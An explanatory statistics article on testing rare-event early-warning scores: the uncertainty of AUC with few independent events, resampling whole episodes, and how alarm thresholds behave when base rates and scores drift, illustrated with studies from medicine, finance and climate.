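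Replacing a missing AUC with 0.5 is also wrong. If nine windows have an AUC of 0.8 and the tenth has no events, counting the tenth as 0.5 lowers the mean to 0.77. The tester should leave that window out of the average and say so. Its number of alarms and false positive rate are still worth publishing, because they don't require events and would reveal a score that raised hundreds of alarms in a year without any.

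Merging a window that has no events with its neighbor makes it possible to calculate an AUC, but it again compares units from different windows. Suppose one year has 50 events and an AUC of 0.8, the next year has no events, and each year has 1,000 units. The merged AUC could range from 0.39, if all scores in the second year were higher than those in the first, to 0.90, if they were all lower.

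## How many independent events a test window needs

The AUC of a window with one event depends entirely on where that event ranked. With ten events the AUC is less erratic, but it can still change a lot between windows even if the score is as good as before. Before explaining a fall in AUC, a tester should work out how large a fall chance alone could produce. That depends mainly on the number of independent events, which is often much smaller than the number of rows marked as events.

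### The standard error of an AUC

The standard error is the typical distance between the AUC measured in one window and the AUC the same score would have with unlimited cases of the same kind. For n₁ events and n₀ non-events, Hanley and McNeil give

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀),

where A is the AUC, Q₁ is the probability that two random events both score higher than one random non-event, and Q₂ is the probability that one random event scores higher than two random non-events. The two Q terms are needed because many pairs share an event or a non-event, so the pairs aren't independent. A tester can count Q₁ and Q₂ in the data or use the approximations

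Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

For an AUC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. With 10 events and 990 non-events, SE² is (0.16 + 0.24 + 70.33)/9,900 = 0.00714, so the standard error is 0.085. The table gives the standard error for other numbers of events among 1,000 units, along with the smallest difference in AUC between two such windows that would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

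| Events among 1,000 units | Standard error at an AUC of 0.80 | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 0.069 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.038 | 0.11 |
| 122 | 0.025 | 0.07 |

Adding non-events hardly reduces the standard error. With ten events, it is 0.086 with 90 non-events, 0.085 with 990 and 0.084 with 9,990. Each event outranks some share of the non-events, and the AUC is the average of these shares. Adding non-events makes each share more precise, but there are still only ten shares to average. At an AUC of 0.80 the shares have a standard deviation of √(Q₂ − A²) = 0.267, so when non-events are plentiful the standard error is about 0.267/√n₁, and halving it takes four times as many events.

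The approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ assume that scores follow exponential distributions. Hanley and McNeil found that the assumed distribution makes little difference, which holds when events and non-events are equally numerous. With ten events and 990 non-events, however, the standard error of the AUC would be 0.069 if scores were normally distributed, instead of 0.085. Estimating Q₁ and Q₂ by counting in the data avoids the assumption, but the estimates are rough with only ten events.

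### A fall from 0.80 to 0.70

Suppose the AUC is 0.80 in one window and 0.70 in the next, with ten events among 1,000 units in each. The standard errors are 0.085 and 0.093. For separate windows the squared standard errors add, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.085² + 0.093²) = 0.126. The fall of 0.10 is smaller than one standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of 0.15 to a fall of 0.35, so the data are compatible with a better score as well as a much worse one. If the true AUC had stayed at 0.80, a fall of 0.10 or more would still occur about one time in five.

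Even 50 events per window are too few to establish that the AUC fell, because the interval for the change runs from a rise of 0.01 to a fall of 0.21. Hanley and McNeil calculate that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 158 events and 158 non-events for each AUC to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.70 and 0.80. When non-events are plentiful, the same method gives a requirement of about 100 events per window.

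Testers who follow a score over many windows naturally notice the best and worst ones, which can differ widely by chance. In ten windows with ten events each and a true AUC of 0.80 throughout, the highest and lowest measured AUCs would differ by about 0.26 on average.

In the earlier example with a fixed event threshold, the recession lowered the expected AUC from 0.833 to 0.764 although the score's correlation with losses hadn't changed. With 15 events in the calm year and 122 in the recession, that fall is about one standard error, so a single pair of years couldn't reveal it. A rise from 0.60 to 0.85 between the same two years would be about three standard errors and would need an explanation.

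Comparing two scores in the same window is easier than comparing AUCs from separate windows. A hard-to-predict event lowers both scores' AUCs, so much of the chance variation cancels out in the difference. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) accounts for this by estimating the correlation between the two AUCs. With 50 events, two AUCs of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.024, compared with 0.054 for separate windows. The gap between an old and a new version of a score is therefore less noisy than either version's change over time, which is another reason to keep the old version as a benchmark.

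### The number of events or the event rate

The formula implies that a low base rate does not harm the AUC if the window is large enough to contain many events. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (Minus, Coley and colleagues, 2025) tested this with records from 3,081,420 mental health patients, using one visit for each. The event was a suicide attempt within 90 days of the visit, which occurred after 0.92% of visits. The models had 149 predictors.

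The researchers kept the real predictors but simulated the outcomes so they could set the event rate at 0.46%, 0.92% or 1.84%. They drew samples of 5,000 to 1,000,000 visits and fitted three kinds of model to each: logistic regression; ridge regression, a variant that shrinks the coefficients; and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They estimated each model's AUC by cross-validation, testing it on each tenth of the sample after training it on the other nine tenths. They then compared this estimate with the model's performance on 1.6 million other simulated cases. They repeated the process 2,500 times for each combination of event rate, sample size and model.

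The number of events, which were the smaller class, determined the bias of the estimated AUC and how often its 95% confidence interval contained the true value. With about 1,000 events, the bias was close to zero and the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time at all three event rates. Precision, accuracy and the Brier score depended on the event rate as well as the number of events.

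Their results for the true positive rate show the same pattern. The table gives the width of its 95% interval when the 10% of patients with the highest random-forest scores receive an alarm. Each row compares two samples with the same number of events but different event rates:

| Events | Width at the lower event rate | Width at twice that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.319 (10,000 visits) | 0.317 (5,000 visits) |
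| 92 | 0.210 (10,000 visits) | 0.216 (5,000 visits) |
| 460 | 0.097 (100,000 visits) | 0.089 (50,000 visits) |

A test window doesn't need 1,000 events. Minus and colleagues used the same events to build and test their models, and some of their samples were far too small for building one. With 5,000 visits and an event rate of 0.46%, they fitted a logistic regression with 149 predictors to about 23 events. Its true AUC was 0.53, compared with 0.86 when they used a million visits. When someone tests a finished score, the measured AUC is right on average however few events there are, and only chance variation remains. With 1,000 independent events and an AUC of 0.80, the standard error would be 0.008, which is more precise than most users need.

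### Why rows are not independent events

Every standard error so far assumes that each event is independent. This assumption fails when one episode fills many rows. With a 20-day horizon, five episodes can produce 100 rows marked as events. The score changes little from one day to the next, so if it ranks one of an episode's rows highly, it will probably rank the other 19 highly too.

If each episode has m rows and the shares of non-events that they outrank have a correlation of ρ within an episode, then

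effective number of events = number of event rows / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.9, the 100 rows are equivalent to 5.5 independent events. The standard error is then about 0.11, compared with the 0.027 that the formula gives for 100 independent events. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the rows are equivalent to fewer than ten independent events.

Long horizons also make neighboring labels overlap. If the label records whether the market falls sharply in the next 63 trading days, today's label and tomorrow's share 62 of those days. A year has about 250 trading days, which is only enough for about four non-overlapping horizons. The overlap affects non-events too, since one quiet quarter produces dozens of nearly identical ones.

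Scoring each unit only once a year removes both kinds of repetition, but units can still share shocks. The 50 firms with the worst losses might include ten from each of five struggling industries. A correlation of 0.2 within each industry would reduce the 50 events to the equivalent of 18 independent events and raise the standard error from 0.038 to 0.063. A shock to the whole economy is harder to allow for, because a single year contains only one, and that year's data cannot show how the score would have performed under a different one.

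### Counting episodes and leaving a gap

The first remedy is to count episodes and publish that number next to the AUC. This requires a rule for when one episode ends and another begins, and the count can depend heavily on that rule. In the mildew data of *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series*, an event is the first day of mildew risk after a minimum number of days without it. The test year has nine events if the minimum is three days, eight if it is five and only three if it is seven. The tester should choose the rule before seeing the results. It also helps to weight each event row by one divided by the number of event rows in its episode, so that long and short episodes count equally in the AUC.

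The second remedy is to leave a gap between the training data and the test window that is at least as long as the horizon. Without this gap, if the horizon is 20 days and the test starts in January, the training labels for late December would depend on the same prices as the first test labels. Inputs that summarize earlier data can require a longer gap, as in Singh's stock data. The vineyard study leaves out every row whose inputs or target dates would cross from one year into another.

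A gap between the training and test windows reduces leakage between them, but it doesn't make the rows inside the test window independent. The standard error still has to reflect the number of episodes, which is smaller than the number of rows.

### Resampling whole episodes

A tester can estimate the standard error without a formula by bootstrapping, which means drawing cases from the test window at random with replacement, recalculating the AUC, and repeating this at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting AUCs gives a 95% confidence interval. Drawing related rows one at a time would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow, so the tester should draw them in whole groups.

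*Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) does this for breast scans. It draws patients rather than images, keeps all the images of each patient drawn, and repeats this 2,000 times. According to the paper, the DeLong test, a common way to calculate the uncertainty of an AUC, doesn't suit such data because it assumes independent observations.

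Groups are harder to define when units share shocks and events also persist over time. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015) resamples in two steps, first drawing units and then drawing blocks of consecutive periods, using the same blocks for every unit. This preserves both the persistence within each block and the shocks that units share.

A block should be at least as long as the horizon plus a typical episode, but longer blocks leave fewer to draw from. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, draws whole calendar weeks of outages and checks some results with 14-day blocks. Outages in different weeks can share reference periods in its comparisons, which makes the weeks dependent. It acknowledges that the longer blocks reduce this dependence but don't remove it.

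Some draws may contain no events, which leaves the AUC undefined. If only two of 20 blocks contain events, 12% of draws have none. *AIDA* uses a ratio whose denominator can be zero, and reports an interval only if the denominator is positive in at least 95% of draws. A tester could similarly report an interval for the AUC only if it is defined in at least 95% of draws.

Bootstrapping can't make up for a lack of events. Tasche's *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009) points out that five defaults allow only 126 different resamples of the defaults, six allow 462 and seven allow 1,716. Tasche also simulated credit scores with a known AUC of 0.716, using 5 to 50 defaults and 250 surviving borrowers. With 15 or fewer defaults, the nominal 95% intervals missed the true AUC too often. Intervals based on a standard-error formula did better than bootstrap intervals but also fell short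 of 95%. Tasche ran only 100 simulations for each number of defaults, which is enough to reveal a large shortfall but not to measure it precisely.

The bootstrap fails completely when the window contains only one event. In the earlier example, the one new mass killing occurred in a country ranked 17th out of 160. Resampling the other 159 countries gives an interval of about 0.85 to 0.95 around the AUC of 0.90, which looks precise even though the AUC depends entirely on one country's rank.

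### Eight outbreaks in a vineyard

The vineyard study is a good example of cautious reporting. Its models predict whether a new period of mildew risk will begin in three to seven days. The data come from one vineyard, with 2020 and 2021 used for training, 2022 for choosing settings and 2023 for the final test. The training years have 16 events, which produced 75 rows marked as events, but the test year has only eight.

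Two neural networks that used only the date each gave warning of seven of the eight events. A simple baseline using the average risk in each calendar month caught six. The study gives 95% intervals of 53% to 98% for seven out of eight and 41% to 93% for six out of eight, and concludes that a difference of one event doesn't establish that either method is better. Because both methods were tested on the same eight events, it would be better to compare the events that only one of them caught than to check whether the intervals overlap. The conclusion would be the same, since the networks' net advantage is one event.

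Because the networks' training depends partly on chance, each one was trained five times from different random starting points. The better network's AUC was 0.913, with a standard deviation of 0.007 across the five runs. This standard deviation measures only the variation between training runs, though a reader could easily mistake it for the uncertainty of the AUC. With eight independent events, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.07, ten times as large. The study warns that repeated training runs don't add independent events.

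The events are also a substitute for what a grower would want to predict, because the study took them from records of fungicide treatment. A model given only the date may therefore have learned when the vineyard usually sprays. More test years at the same vineyard would narrow the intervals but would not show whether this had happened.

### Nine episodes of market stress

With so few episodes, small choices in the design of a test can decide which score comes out ahead. Liu (2026), in *Leakage-Safe Benchmark Design for Market-Stress Early Warning*, compared three ways of predicting large market falls: a random forest, XGBoost (a program that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before) and a simple baseline based on volatility. Liu varied five parts of the test:

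- the event threshold, a fall of 8% or 10%
- the horizon, 20 or 63 trading days
- the training data, either all earlier data or a moving window of recent data
- the inputs, a smaller or a larger set
- the rule for setting the alarm threshold

This gives 32 versions of the test. The random forest had the highest area under the precision-recall curve in 18 of them and XGBoost in 10. XGBoost benefited more from the larger set of inputs and from training on all earlier data. The random forest's AUC-ROC differed by 0.64 between its best and worst versions, so how good it looks depends heavily on which version is reported.

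Liu's main version uses the 8% threshold and the 63-day horizon, and its test data contain nine episodes of market stress. The random forest and the volatility baseline each detected four, and XGBoost detected three. The AUCs were 0.523 for the random forest, 0.511 for XGBoost and 0.360 for the baseline. With nine independent events, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.10, so the difference between the random forest and XGBoost is no evidence that either is better. Even the baseline's AUC could come from a score with no skill. At the 10% threshold, events were so scarce that several measures were zero or undefined.

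Liu presents the changes in ranking as evidence that the design of a test affects its conclusions. Some of the changes may have a simpler cause. Models that perform about equally well on a handful of episodes will swap places whenever a change in the test adds, removes or relabels one or two of them. The 32 versions also draw on the same market history, so winning 18 of them is much weaker evidence than winning 18 independent tests. (Liu tests each model on the period immediately after its training data, which is safe with a 63-day horizon only if training leaves out labels that depend on the test period.)

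### Short windows and long ones

A long window contains more events, but it averages over any change in the score's performance. Tasche describes this dilemma for banks. A bank that wants to know how well its credit score works now should look at defaults from a year or less, but a typical portfolio of large borrowers includes at most 1,000 of them, and fewer than 20 may default in a year. With 20 defaults, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.06.

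The best length depends on how the score deteriorates. Suppose its AUC starts near 0.80 and falls by 0.02 every year, there are 50 independent events a year, and the tester compares two consecutive windows by averaging the yearly AUCs in each:

| Years in each window | Expected fall between windows | Standard error of the difference | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.054 | 0.4 |
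| 2 | 0.04 | 0.038 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.031 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.027 | 3.0 |

A tester would almost never detect this decline with yearly windows but probably would with windows of three or four years. If there were only ten events a year, each window would need to cover more than five years, so the tester would need over a decade of data.

Short windows are better for detecting a sudden failure. If the AUC drops from 0.80 to 0.65 for one year and then recovers, the drop between yearly windows is 2.6 standard errors. With three-year windows, the drop shrinks to 0.05, or 1.6 standard errors.

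The trade-off remains when a three-year window slides forward one year at a time, because neighboring windows share two years of events. One badly ranked group of events therefore lowers three consecutive points on the chart, which can look like a lasting decline.

A tester can also look for more events within the same period. Adding units helps if their shocks are largely separate from those of the units already included. Lowering the event threshold adds events, but they are milder, and that alone may change the AUC. Lengthening the horizon mostly adds rows for the same episodes, which raises the event count but adds little evidence.

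## Whether an alarm threshold carries over to the next window

A score can have an AUC of 0.80 in every test window and still be unusable as a warning system. AUC depends only on the order of the scores within a window, but the number of alarms depends on where the scores lie relative to the alarm threshold. If every score rises by the same amount, the AUC stays the same but the number of alarms can grow.

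### The same AUC with twice as many alarms

Suppose the forecaster gives each of the 1,000 units a score out of 100, and 50 of them have an event. The scores of non-events follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40, and those of events one with a mean of 52, both with a standard deviation of 10. The AUC is then 0.80. The forecaster raises an alarm for every score of 54 or more. The following year one of the inputs is on a different scale and every score rises by five points, but the base rate and the ranking stay the same:

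| | AUC | Alarms | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.80 | 98 | 21 | 77 | 21% |
| Second year | 0.80 | 206 | 31 | 175 | 15% |

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a commercial model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alarm threshold stayed at a score of 6. Between the third week before the hospitals' first COVID-19 patients in 2020 and the third week after, alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported too many. The hospitals had canceled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Many of the extra alerts may therefore have been correct, but the study did not measure accuracy.

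AUC can rise even as forecasts become too high or too low on average. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would need a bed. Its AUC was 0.860 in those years and averaged 0.875 from 2018 to 2023, while the average error in the predicted number of beds needed per day grew from 0.04 to 7.42. The first error is especially low because a model usually matches the totals in its own training data. About 30% of visits led to admission, so these are not rare events, but a rare-event score can drift in the same way. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), three credit models had slightly higher AUCs in a later period, but their Brier scores worsened by 0.047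 to 0.049, which is consistent with a higher default rate.

### Four rules for raising alarms

The forecaster can keep the same cut-off on the score, set it by z-score, issue a fixed number of alarms, or warn whenever warning has a lower expected cost than not warning. The table compares these rules at three base rates, assuming that events and non-events keep their score distributions from the first year of the example, so the AUC is 0.80 throughout.

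| Rule | Calm year (15 events) | Typical year (50 events) | Recession (120 events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 54 | 86 alarms, 6 hits | 98 alarms, 21 hits | 122 alarms, 50 hits |
| z-score of at least 1.3 | 97 alarms, 7 hits | 97 alarms, 21 hits | 98 alarms, 44 hits |
| The 98 highest scores | 98 alarms, 7 hits | 98 alarms, 21 hits | 98 alarms, 44 hits |
| Lowest expected cost | 9 alarms, 2 hits | 98 alarms, 21 hits | 327 alarms, 87 hits |

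Keeping the alarm threshold at a fixed score holds the true positive rate at 42% and the false positive rate at 8%. The number of alarms changes moderately, but precision rises from 7% in the calm year to 42% in the recession. The five-point rise in scores would increase both rates.

A z-score rule standardizes the scores before applying a cut-off. The table standardizes each year's scores against that same year's scores, which is possible because the forecaster knows them before raising any alarms. The five-point rise then has no effect. With the previous year as the reference, the forecaster would still issue about 205 alarms in the first year of the rise. Because the rule keeps the number of alarms nearly constant, it catches a smaller share of events when they become more common (37% in the recession). It also hides a real increase in risk that raises every score, just as it removes the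 effect of a change of scale.

A z-score can't correct for a change in the shape of the distribution. *REDNET-ML* (2026), which warns of harmful algal blooms off Oman, compared its scores for 2025 with those for 2017–2024. Typical scores were lower in 2025, but the upper tail was heavier. At some score level, the share of cases below it differed between the two periods by 44 to 67 percentage points, depending on the plant. A percentile handles changes of shape better. Singh replaced each score with its percentile among the scores the same model gave in the preceding validation period. For the five-day horizon, this raised the pooled AUC over five test windows from 0.541 to 0.878 without reordering the stocks within any window.

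*KAISEN* (2026) tests alarms for changes in clinical risk models, with thresholds of 4, 6 or 8 standard deviations of recent history. It used the highest threshold for the noisiest data, even though the change was hardest to see there. *KAISEN* recommends choosing a target false-alarm rate in advance, calibrating the threshold on data from the population where the system will run, and recalibrating when that population changes.

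**A fixed number of alarms** keeps the workload constant, which suits an agency that can inspect 98 firms a year. Precision rises from 7% in the calm year to 45% in the recession, while the share of events caught falls from 45% to 37%. Because the number of alarms is fixed, it can't show that danger has increased. If the 24 hospitals had kept to 953 alerts a day, they would have flagged 14% of their remaining patients instead of 21%, and some of those left out might have needed help.

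**The expected-cost rule** needs a probability p for each unit. Not warning costs p times the cost of a miss, on average, and warning costs (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. If a miss costs R times as much as a false alarm, the forecaster should warn when

p > 1 / (1 + R).

With R = 7.3 the cut-off is a 12% risk in every year. A unit reaches that risk at a score of 54 in the typical year, 46 in the recession and 64 in the calm year. Precision changes relatively little (from 18% to 27%), but the workload grows from 9 alarms to 327. In the recession the mistakes are equivalent to about 480 false alarms, compared with 580 under the fixed score and 610 under the fixed number. A forecaster who doesn't update the probabilities for the new base rate loses this advantage, because a fixed cut-off on outdated probabilities gives the same alarms as a fixed score.

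### Why re-optimized thresholds are unstable

Economists who build warning models for financial crises often estimate the probability of a crisis for each country and period, then choose the alarm threshold that would have given the lowest loss on past data. They choose it again whenever new data arrive. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, argue that this method fits the threshold to chance patterns in the data.

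They measure cost as

µ × (misses / N) + (1 − µ) × (false alarms / N),

where N is the number of cases and µ expresses how much the user cares about misses. With µ = 0.8, a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm. Suppose the forecaster raises the threshold λ slightly. The cases that lose their alarm all have a probability close to λ. If f(λ) is the density of such cases, the change adds µλf(λ) to the cost of misses and saves (1 − µ)(1 − λ)f(λ) in false alarms. The two are equal when λ = 1 − µ. The density cancels out, so the best threshold depends only on the user's preferences, provided that the probabilities are right.

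For µ = 0.8 the threshold should therefore be 20%. Sarlin and von Schweinitz re-estimated a model of systemic financial crises in 28 countries every quarter from 2005 to 2009, and the optimized threshold varied between about 13% and 28%. A country with a steady 20% risk would have moved in and out of the warning zone without any change in its economy, and its government could hardly have justified a change of policy on those grounds.

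In a simulation with predictors unrelated to the events, the true saving was zero, but the optimized threshold made the model seem useful. On the cost scale above, the apparent saving was 0.03 with 100 observations, 0.01 with 1,000 and 0.0018 with 10,000.

They propose two alternatives. The first is to fix the threshold at 1 − µ before estimating anything. The second is to weight pre-crisis observations by µ and the rest by 1 − µ when estimating the model, then warn whenever the estimated probability exceeds 50%. Weighting multiplies the odds of a crisis by µ/(1 − µ), so a true probability of 1 − µ becomes 50%. With a correctly specified model and plenty of data, the two methods would therefore warn about the same cases.

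The methods were compared on a crisis model estimated on data up to early 2005 and tested on the next nine quarters. Each method's score was the fraction by which it reduced the loss from always warning or never warning, whichever loss was smaller. For users with µ of at least 0.7, weighting scored on average 0.1 higher than the optimized threshold, and the preset threshold scored 0.03 higher. A model of currency crises gave similar results.

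These gains are modest. In the simulations, the alternatives beat the optimized threshold in only slightly more than half of cases, and most differences were not statistically significant. They did better on average because the optimized threshold did much worse when it was wrong. The nine test quarters also led up to a single global crisis, so the 28 countries provide far fewer than 28 independent tests. In the abstract of the journal version, Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2021) claim only "similar or better" performance on new data. The stronger argument for their approach is that the optimized threshold is unstable.

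The preset threshold stays constant only if the user attaches a cost to each mistake. Some economists instead weight the two error rates, with θ for the share of events missed and 1 − θ for the false positive rate. The best threshold is then

(1 − θ)π / ((1 − θ)π + θ(1 − π)),

which moves with the base rate π. With equal weights it equals π. A user who gives the error rates equal weight is therefore treating a miss as 19 times as costly as a false alarm when 5% of cases are events, but only 7.3 times as costly when 12% are. Few users would want the cost of a miss to change in this way.

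### Recalibrating the probabilities or the threshold

A preset threshold fails if the probabilities drift, so *An explainable streaming early identification model for early neurological deterioration* suggests re-estimating the alarm threshold at regular intervals from recent local cases, though the study did not test this. A forecaster can instead update the probabilities and leave the threshold alone, which would resolve the apparent conflict with Sarlin and von Schweinitz.

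How much updating a score needs depends on what has changed. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* distinguishes level drift, where predictions are all too high or all too low but the inputs keep their relative importance, from structural drift, where the relationships between inputs and outcome change. Re-estimating the baseline risk corrects level drift, but structural drift requires a new model. In the study's intensive-care data, 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed between periods, yet a model tested on the later period mainly showed level drift. Correcting the level means estimating only one number, which takes fewer events than fitting a whole model. In the example with the five-point rise, this correction would restore the original 98 alarms.

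### Singh's budget of false alerts

Singh tested whether a threshold chosen to limit false alerts would keep to the limit later. The event was again the start of an abnormal acceleration in a stock's price, here with a horizon of ten trading days. Singh chose thresholds on half a year of validation data to produce 0.5, 1 or 2 false alerts per stock per year, froze them and, after a gap, applied them to the next half-year. Alerts for the same stock within five days counted as one. The results are averages over five test windows:

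| Target false alerts per stock per year | Observed | Episodes detected | Median lead in trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 11.5% | 5.4 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 24.1% | 5.9 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 42.5% | 6.5 |

The observed rates were 22% above the lowest target, 3% above the middle one and 18% below the highest. Errors in opposite directions may have canceled out in the averages, so a single half-year could have been much further off. The result also depends on the model, which was trained on 2.5% of the available rows, with extra weight on the rare events. A model trained on all the rows produced 1.16, 1.51 and 1.84 false alerts for the same targets, and the first figure is more than double its target.

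Meeting the budget doesn't make the alerts reliable. About 0.7% of the stock-days tested were followed by an event within ten days, which implies roughly 0.18 new episodes per stock per year. At the middle target the model detected 24.1% of these episodes, so it raised about 24 false alerts for each one it detected. That may be acceptable if an alert only prompts someone to look at a chart.

A frozen threshold doesn't help when the ranking itself fails. In the second half of 2010, the model trained on all the rows had an AUC of 0.137 at the ten-day horizon, so it usually ranked events below non-events. The inputs had shifted less than in another window where the ranking held up, so monitoring the inputs alone would probably have missed the problem. Singh found that the relationships between the outcome and four of the inputs, all measures of volatility or skewness, had reversed. Checking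 these relationships on recent labeled data before issuing alerts might catch such a failure, but one bad window is too little evidence to judge how well that works.

### When the best threshold moves as the event approaches

Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026), in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*, give an example of two scores with almost the same AUC, only one of which has a threshold that carries over. They used a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents that could collapse if too much fresh water enters the North Atlantic. In their simulations, the flow of fresh water increases for 100 years, stays high for 300 and then declines over 200. Random variations determine whether the circulation collapses. They compared 100 runs in which it collapsed with 100 in which it did not.

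One score was the salinity of the northern Atlantic. The other, calculated from the model's equations and the planned flow of fresh water, was the distance between the ocean's current state and the boundary that separates future collapse from recovery. Both scores had an AUC of about 0.5 for the first 100 years and close to 1 by year 400, when the flow of fresh water began to decline. The AUC depended on how far ahead the warning came, so an average over all years would not have accurately described the early or late warnings.

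The best threshold for salinity also changed considerably over time, while the best threshold for the distance stayed much closer to zero. The two scores performed about equally well with the best threshold for each year, but with one fixed threshold, salinity did much worse and the distance did almost as well as before. A user needs a fixed threshold, or at least a rule for moving it, because nobody can find the best one until the outcomes are known.

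The comparison is somewhat unfair to salinity. Ritchie and colleagues fixed its threshold at the level that first separated the two groups perfectly, which happened late in the simulation, so it was bound to miss early signs. Calculating the distance also requires knowing the future flow of fresh water, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Half the runs collapsed, so we can learn little from the study about precision when collapse is rare.

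### Measures restricted to usable alarms

Partial AUC leaves out the alarm thresholds that nobody would use. A tester chooses the highest tolerable false positive rate, say 10%, and measures the area under the ROC curve from 0 to that point. Dividing that area by 0.10 gives the average true positive rate over the range. For the score with an AUC of 0.80, the average is about 31%, compared with 5% for random scores. If two ROC curves cross, a small change in the limit can change which score ranks higher, so the tester should set the limit before seeing the results.

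A change in the base rate alone leaves partial AUC the same but changes the range of usable thresholds. In a South Korean survey of critical-care doctors, the median respondent wanted at least 28.5% of alarms to be real. A sepsis model in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* had an AUC of 0.86, but only 14.5% of its alarms were real at the chosen threshold.

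Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues (2026), in *Partial VOROS*, who cite the survey, include such requirements in the measure itself. The user sets a minimum precision α and a maximum number of alarms κ. For n₁ events and n₀ non-events, a point on the ROC curve is usable if

TPR ≥ FPR × (α / (1 − α)) × (n₀ / n₁) and n₁ × TPR + n₀ × FPR ≤ κ.

Each condition is a straight line on the ROC plot, and the usable region lies between the lines. Suppose the user of the example score wants a precision of at least 25% and can handle 100 alarms:

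| | Calm year | Typical year | Recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Most alarms within both limits | 3 | 68 | 100 |
| Share of events caught | 5% | 34% | 37% |

The score is practically useless to this user in the calm year, although its AUC is as high as in the recession. The user is limited by precision in the calm and typical years, and by the number of alarms in the recession.

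Partial VOROS summarizes a score's performance in the usable region as a single number. For a given ratio between the costs of a false alarm and a miss, the tester finds the score's lowest-cost usable threshold and calculates the share of the region with a higher cost. The measure averages this share over the cost ratios the user considers plausible. It usually ranges from 0, for never issuing an alarm, to 1, for the best possible result within the limits. VOROS stands for "volume over the ROC surface", because the cost ratio adds a third dimension to the ROC plot.

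Ratigan and colleagues applied the measure to three of the hospital scores that Edelson and colleagues had compared. NEWS2 did best when the user required high precision and could handle few alarms. The Rothman Index did best when the user could handle few alarms but required less precision, and NEWS did best once the user could handle alarms on more than 5% of cases. The exact boundaries are doubtful because the analysis assumes a base rate of 4.6%, but the rates that Edelson and colleagues published imply that an event followed only about 1.1% of readings. At that rate, the precision line would be more than four times as steep.

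Partial VOROS values from windows with different base rates are not comparable, because the usable region changes with the base rate. The metric is better suited to choosing between scores for one window than to following a score over time.

A threshold that meets a performance limit on one dataset can fail to meet it on new data, even when the base rate is the same. Ratigan and colleagues used 19,267 patient stays to choose models and thresholds for predicting deaths in intensive care, then tested them on another 19,267 stays from the same source. The base rate was 11.4% in both groups. Some thresholds that met a minimum precision of 50% in the first group fell below it in the second, in one case to 44%. The researchers suggest setting such limits slightly stricter than the user needs.
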